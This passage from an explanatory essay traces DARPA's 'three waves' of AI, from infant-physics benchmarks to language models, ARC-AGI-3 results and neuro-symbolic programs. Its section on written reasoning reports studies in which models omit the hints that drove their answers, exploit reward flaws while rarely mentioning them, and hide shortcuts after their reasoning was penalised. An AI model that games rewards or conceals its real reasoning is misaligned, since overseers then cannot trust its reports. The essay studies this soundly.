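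Moore, Oakes and colleagues, in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describe PIAGET, a set of tests they built for the program on this principle. One test concerns spatiotemporal continuity, the rule that an object moves along an unbroken path and does not skip part of it. In the version with screens, a scene runs like this:

1. Two screens lift to show that there is nothing behind them, and come down again.
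2. An object enters from one side and passes behind the nearer screen.
3. In a plausible scene, it appears in the gap between the screens, passes behind the other one and comes out. In an implausible scene, it never appears in the gap but still comes out at the far side.
4. The system labels the scene plausible or implausible.

The psychologists varied four things. The object could move straight across, move across while approaching or receding, or fly in an arc. The scene could be plausible or implausible, with or without screens, and the object could be familiar or unfamiliar. This 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 design gives 24 combinations. For designs of this kind, the team generated fifty fixed sets of scenes, keeping details such as wall colour the same within each set and changing them between sets.

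The design makes failures easier to explain. Without screens, the object in an implausible scene vanishes in plain view and reappears farther along, which a system might catch by comparing consecutive frames. With screens, the system must track the hidden object and work out when it should emerge. If a system does well without screens but badly with them, the fault is probably in how it represents hidden objects.

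That is roughly what happened. In plausible scenes, the program's systems did better, on average, when nothing hid the object. They also did better when objects moved in straight lines than in arcs, and some systems handled unfamiliar objects much better than others did. All of them were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than to call an implausible scene plausible, and Moore and colleagues saw this bias in every test of object understanding they had run.

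The bias affects how the scores should be interpreted, because a system that called every scene implausible would catch every violation. The psychologists therefore included scenes in which almost nothing happened, to measure how readily each system called a scene implausible. Training may have contributed to the bias. The scene generator that teams received produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes and movements in the test, so a system that had learned to flag anything unfamiliar would also flag plausible test scenes that contained them.

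### Infants against neural networks

Another of the program's evaluation teams tested how well systems understand agents. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes silent films in which simple shapes move around a grid. In one task, an agent goes eight times to the same object out of two, and that object stays in about the same place. Then the objects swap positions. Someone who thinks the agent wants that object will expect the agent to go to its new position, while a system that only compares pictures will predict the old path, which now leads to the wrong object.

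Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the films to 11-month-olds over video calls and to three neural networks trained on thousands of similar films. Two of the networks learned to predict the agent's next move, and the third learned to predict the next frame. The researchers measured each network's surprise by its largest prediction error.

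In the main experiment, the 58 infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of six tasks. They expected the agent to pursue the same object when the object moved, and they expected an agent that had taken efficient routes to keep doing so. One network predicted that the agent would return to the old location, and the other two did not favor either outcome. All three predicted, more strongly than the infants did, that efficient agents would stay efficient, but they did not predict efficient routes for agents that had previously wandered needlessly.

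The networks scored from 0.297 to 0.492 on a measure of distance from the infants' responses, where lower is closer. A hypothetical model that was never surprised scored 0.143. This counts against the networks, but it also reflects how weakly the infants reacted in most tasks. Stojnić and colleagues argue that infants expect efficiency even from agents that had been inefficient. They base this on finding no significant difference between two tasks, but infants' looking times also did not differ significantly within the task that used inefficient agents.

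This exposed a problem with DARPA's benchmark. Earlier experiments had suggested that infants could do most of what the six tasks required, but the infants who watched these films did not show those abilities. A machine's failure on the same four tasks would therefore hardly show that it lacked an infant's common sense.

A related test from IBM, MIT and Harvard, also made for the program, is more directly relevant to explanatory models. According to IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021), a model that passes at human level must have some representation of how agents plan, including what they gain and how much effort it takes. The researchers said a model could either learn this or have it built in.

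### No final score

No published result shows whether the infant strand met its targets. Moore and colleagues described the tests' design but gave no overall scores. DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had improved in a series of experiments, but its *MCS* page lists the program's aims and no results. The PIAGET grant ended in 2024, and the publication list of Moore, one of its psychologists, contains no paper with final scores.

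Moore has since discussed the program. The announcement of his talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, promises a "post-mortem evaluation" and an account of the weaknesses the program exposed. The summary of a 2025 interview with him, Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, says that tools built on large language models lack a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. Without scores, nobody outside the program can tell how close its systems came to 80%.

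### Why text fell first

The question strand suited language models unusually well. SWAG and HellaSwag test whether a model can pick the likely next sentence, which is close to what language models learn to do from text. Billions of written words evidently contain enough traces of common sense for a model to choose the sensible ending most of the time, although DARPA had reasoned that people leave common sense unstated. BERT and UNICORN were also trained on thousands of questions in the same form as the test, with the right answers marked. The training data for the infant tests left out implausible scenes and some kinds of object and movement, so a shortcut that worked in training was less likely to work in the test.

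Reading may also be a poor way to learn about objects. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google language model, on infant experiments described in words. LaMDA did fairly well on a single hidden object but badly when it had to keep count as objects came and went behind a curtain. The paper suggests that understanding objects may require visual information. One early model's failure is weak evidence for such a general limit, since better language models might keep count more reliably.

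Models that learn from video offer a more direct test. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) presents Loci-Looped, which tracks objects separately and predicts where they are while hidden. Its measured surprise was significantly higher when a hidden object failed to reappear, although its training videos never showed an object vanishing for good. The test used only 11 videos of one kind of event. According to Scientific American's *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World*, a physics model from Google DeepMind, also inspired by infants, needed much more training on real objects before anyone could use it in a robot.

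Gunning had pointed to another route in 2018, citing research in which a network was given unlabelled video and predicted its own internal description of what would come next, because predicting every pixel had proved too difficult. Meta's V-JEPA took a similar approach on a much larger scale, filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that it distinguished possible from impossible events with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, on IntPhys, the earlier set of physics films whose method PIAGET had adapted. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take in video, scored much closer to chance.

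So scale did help with infant physics once a model learned from the right material in the right way, but the success was narrow. Later in 2025, researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, which tests continuity and three other principles in more complex and realistic scenes. People were almost always right, while most of the models tested, including V-JEPA's successor, did little better than chance.

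## Large language models and the dispute over the third wave, 2020 to 2026

Large language models now do much of what DARPA wanted from third-wave machines, yet people who use DARPA's scheme disagree about which wave the models belong to. Much of the disagreement comes from the scheme itself, which defines the first two waves by how engineers build a system, from written rules or from statistics, and the third mainly by what a system can do. A statistical model that adapts to new situations therefore fits both the second wave and the third.

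DARPA's descriptions of the third wave don't settle whether large language models belong to it, because they mix the ability to adapt with ways of achieving it. In DARPA's text for AI Next, systems are to acquire knowledge "through generative contextual and explanatory models", and it is hard to tell whether a language model contains such models.

### Learning from a few examples

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It could take up a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose someone types these three lines:

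> river → RIVER-5
>
> moon → MOON-4
>
> garden →

A capable model continues with "GARDEN-6". The prompt doesn't state the rule, which is to write the word in capitals and add its number of letters. The answer comes about roughly like this:

1. Software splits the prompt into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer of the network, the model updates the numbers for a fragment using those for earlier fragments that bear on it. In this way the two finished lines affect how the model treats "garden".
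3. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment. The examples make "GARDEN" much likelier than, say, a description of a garden.
4. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

In short, next fragment = *f*(all the text so far). Training fixes the function *f*, and the examples change only what goes into it.

Some in-context learning is closer to recognising a task than to learning one. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly in 76.9% of tests with no worked example and in 99.6% with one. A single example is hardly enough to teach addition, so it probably showed the model which task to perform.

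Launchbury's handwriting reader needed only one or two examples because people had already given it a model of how a hand moves when writing. A language model gets its prior knowledge from text, about 300 billion words and word fragments in GPT-3's case. In-context learning lets users avoid collecting thousands of examples for each new task, but developers must first train the model on far more data.

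The demand is met for a user with two examples, but DARPA still has reasons to care about the training that came before. Matt Turek, deputy director of Launchbury's former office, gave two in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank. He pointed out that the best models train on practically the whole internet, an amount of data the government struggles to match. He also wanted models small enough to run on military devices with no connection to a data centre.

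Some kinds of learning from few examples may not require vast data. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The year's winning system scored 91.25% on a separate, private set of puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner.

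### Unfamiliar games and paid work

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, comes closer to testing contextual adaptation. It puts an agent into a simple turn-based game without stating the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. People can solve all of the games. An agent scores higher if it completes levels in few actions compared with people.

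| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. The Monopoly agent in DARPA's SAIL-ON program, by contrast, could only change values in a sum that its makers had written.

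The large gap between the two set-ups comes from memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The network is the same in both set-ups, so a good part of the adaptation depends on the software around it.

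These games are small and tidy, while the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects. It counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the best agent still falls short on most projects. The index is a weaker test of novelty than ARC-AGI-3, because much freelance work resembles things in a model's training data, but success on it shows that an agent can adapt to what actual clients require.

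A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless software stores it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize's award for papers with a system that keeps a full history of a model's observations and actions and lets the model search it with code. The system avoids catastrophic forgetting only because the network itself never changes, so it does not solve the problem that DARPA's lifelong learning program had set out to solve. A written record can preserve a rule or a fact, but it may preserve less of a skill that is hard to put into words.

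### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

A language model can easily supply the kind of explanation Launchbury wanted in his cat example, but the explanation may be false. Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, said such explanations often bear "no resemblance" to the actual cause. Turek said DARPA's explanation program had also found that people whose first experiences with a system go well tend to trust it too much.

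Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more promising, because the text feeds into the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers took the hint to be the cause and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

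Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space was not the reason. The team also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

These experiments show that written reasoning can omit the decisive cause of a model's answer, but they don't show that it is always uninformative. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing anything down, whereas on a harder problem it may need to rely more on the steps it writes.

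Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a related problem in a much newer system. One training run accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training shapes a model's reasoning as it shapes any other output, so pressure to make the reasoning look good can make it less informative.

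This is a serious gap for a soldier deciding whether to act on a machine's identification of a tank. The CAMEL system from DARPA's explanation program was clumsier, but it derived its explanations from experiments on the agent rather than from the agent's own account.

### Where people place language models

DARPA's leaders have continued to class language models as second-wave AI. In March 2023 Turek placed ChatGPT in that category and said he "hasn't seen any successful examples yet of third wave AI", according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*. He described the third wave as a combination of rules and statistics. In his view, a system that lacks context can misunderstand a goal or achieve it with harmful side effects.

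A year later, at the CSIS event, Turek described the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models with more data become steadily more intelligent. Its supporters argue that a language model can keep getting better at predicting the next word only by building an underlying model of the world. If they are right, statistical learning produces the explanatory models that DARPA expected from a different kind of AI. Turek was sceptical that scaling would lead to human-level intelligence, but said he had never been so uncertain about the right technical approach.

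Launchbury returned to the three waves in a 2023 talk. In the summary Galois published, he complains of "many crazy claims" about ChatGPT and similar models and recommends his scheme as a way to understand these models. The summary does not assign them to a wave.

Others define the third wave more strictly. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, call language models the pinnacle of the second wave. They require a third-wave system to keep learning in real time, whereas language models do almost all their learning before anyone uses them. They reserve the third wave for cognitive architectures, designs that specify all the parts of a mind, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and how they work together. Peter Voss runs a company in this field, and he and Jovanović concede that decades of such projects have shown little commercial promise. Their objection about lasting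 learning is still strong, but their claim that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" is less convincing now than it was in 2023.

A larger group identifies the third wave with neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules or logic. Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021), in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, propose a system with two levels. Neural networks at the lower level pick out objects and relationships from images or text. A program at the upper level stores these in a network of facts and reasons over them by rules. People can inspect each step, and experts can add rare cases, such as an uncommon disease, that the training data hardly covers. Sheth and Thirunarayan also ask why a machine should rediscover from data what people have spent decades writing down and checking.

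d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, make a case based on precision. Suppose a network has learned the function *f*(*x*) = *x* from examples. It may be slightly off, and it may fail for numbers far outside those examples. Once someone knows what the network computes, a symbolic program can do it exactly for every *x*. They propose a cycle that translates rules into a network, trains it, and extracts revised rules from the result.

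*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) restated the argument after ChatGPT's release, calling OpenAI's o1 model "stubbornly poor" at multiplication, formal reasoning, planning and the ARC puzzles. Later models have made much of that list out of date. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

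The neuro-symbolic camp can also claim some credit for that proof. It was written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step by fixed rules, so a neural network did the searching and a symbolic system certified the result. Astra's logical rules for the ARC games also blur the line between neural and symbolic systems, because a language model wrote them. Tran and colleagues' argument holds up best on guarantees. They want proof that a system reasons correctly, and a high test score can't provide it.

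Some writers are not part of this dispute because they define the term differently. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, dates the third wave from the 2010s, includes language models in it, and distinguishes it by practical use and attention to human needs. Xu still lists a lack of causal models among AI's limitations, so the disagreement with DARPA is largely about the name.

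### Fulfilled or bypassed

The best argument that language models fulfilled DARPA's aim rests on how Astra learned to play games, as well as on the models' scores. Launchbury had hoped that machines would learn to structure their own models of the world, which people had done for the handwriting reader. Astra worked out the rules of games that nobody had explained to it, then used those rules to plan. The hint experiments suggest that the rules a model writes down might not reflect how it reached its answer. That seems less likely here, since Astra's plans needed fewer actions than most people's.

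On this view, it doesn't matter that the underlying network learned by statistics. DARPA wanted machines that adapt, and it predicted that building them would require a new kind of AI. That prediction turned out to be too pessimistic about the second wave.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that scale has bypassed adaptation, though the work is not about DARPA's scheme. Kriuk grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks. But people still choose the prompts, the training settings and the information a model retrieves, so scale has "moved, not removed" the human. The model's structure also never changes, so a large language model does not become a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem suits one better.

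The point about people matches the ARC-AGI-3 results, where changing the set-up moved one model's score by almost 48 points. The point about structure is weaker, because a language model can write a decision tree as a program and run it, and DARPA never required a system to rebuild its own network.

A stronger case for "bypassed" is that DARPA wanted explanatory models so that a machine could learn from little data, give its true reasons and show when it was likely to fail. Language models reached much of the performance without these benefits. They must first be trained on huge amounts of data, and the reasons they state can leave out the real one. This argument is much more persuasive on explanation than on adaptation, where the evidence from 2026 favours the models.

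### What DARPA funded next

DARPA conceived its next initiative, AI Forward, before ChatGPT came out, and opened it in 2023. The themes were the theory of AI, its engineering, and teamwork between people and machines. DARPA planned an online workshop that June and another in Boston from late July, after which participants would write short papers proposing topics for it to fund. In DefenseScoop, Turek compared AI development to building a bridge, driving trucks over it, and rebuilding it differently whenever it falls. Bridge engineers can work out in advance which beams will carry the load, and he wanted AI engineers to be able to do the same with the parts of an intelligent system.

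Other programs combined language models with older methods. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software, using models supplied by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Turek expected good entries to pair these models with symbolic programs that analyse code. By Allen's account, no team in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had used machine learning. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) describes federal research leaders promoting the same combination of language models and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.

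DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program, announced in 2022, follows most directly from Launchbury's idea of joining the waves. Its hypothesis is that deeply integrating symbolic and neural methods will produce systems that are robust, handle situations unlike their training data, and supply evidence that people can trust them. DARPA proposed a test in which an autonomous system would have to survey a busy city unaided, identify friendly, hostile and neutral parties, and map safe and dangerous routes.

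Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) puts ANSR's budget at $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. The total, about $47 million, is less than a quarter of the $200 million ceiling on a single contract the Pentagon gave OpenAI in June 2025. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) predicts that ANSR could transform the military use of AI, but neither work reports test results.

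Forecast International reads too much into DARPA's budget when it argues that the agency would not need ANSR if language models had already secured the future of AI as a partner. Turek told the CSIS audience that DARPA should hedge its investments because language models might or might not lead to broad intelligence. DARPA has since continued this hybrid research with CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which seeks general methods for combining machine learning and automated reasoning in one system.
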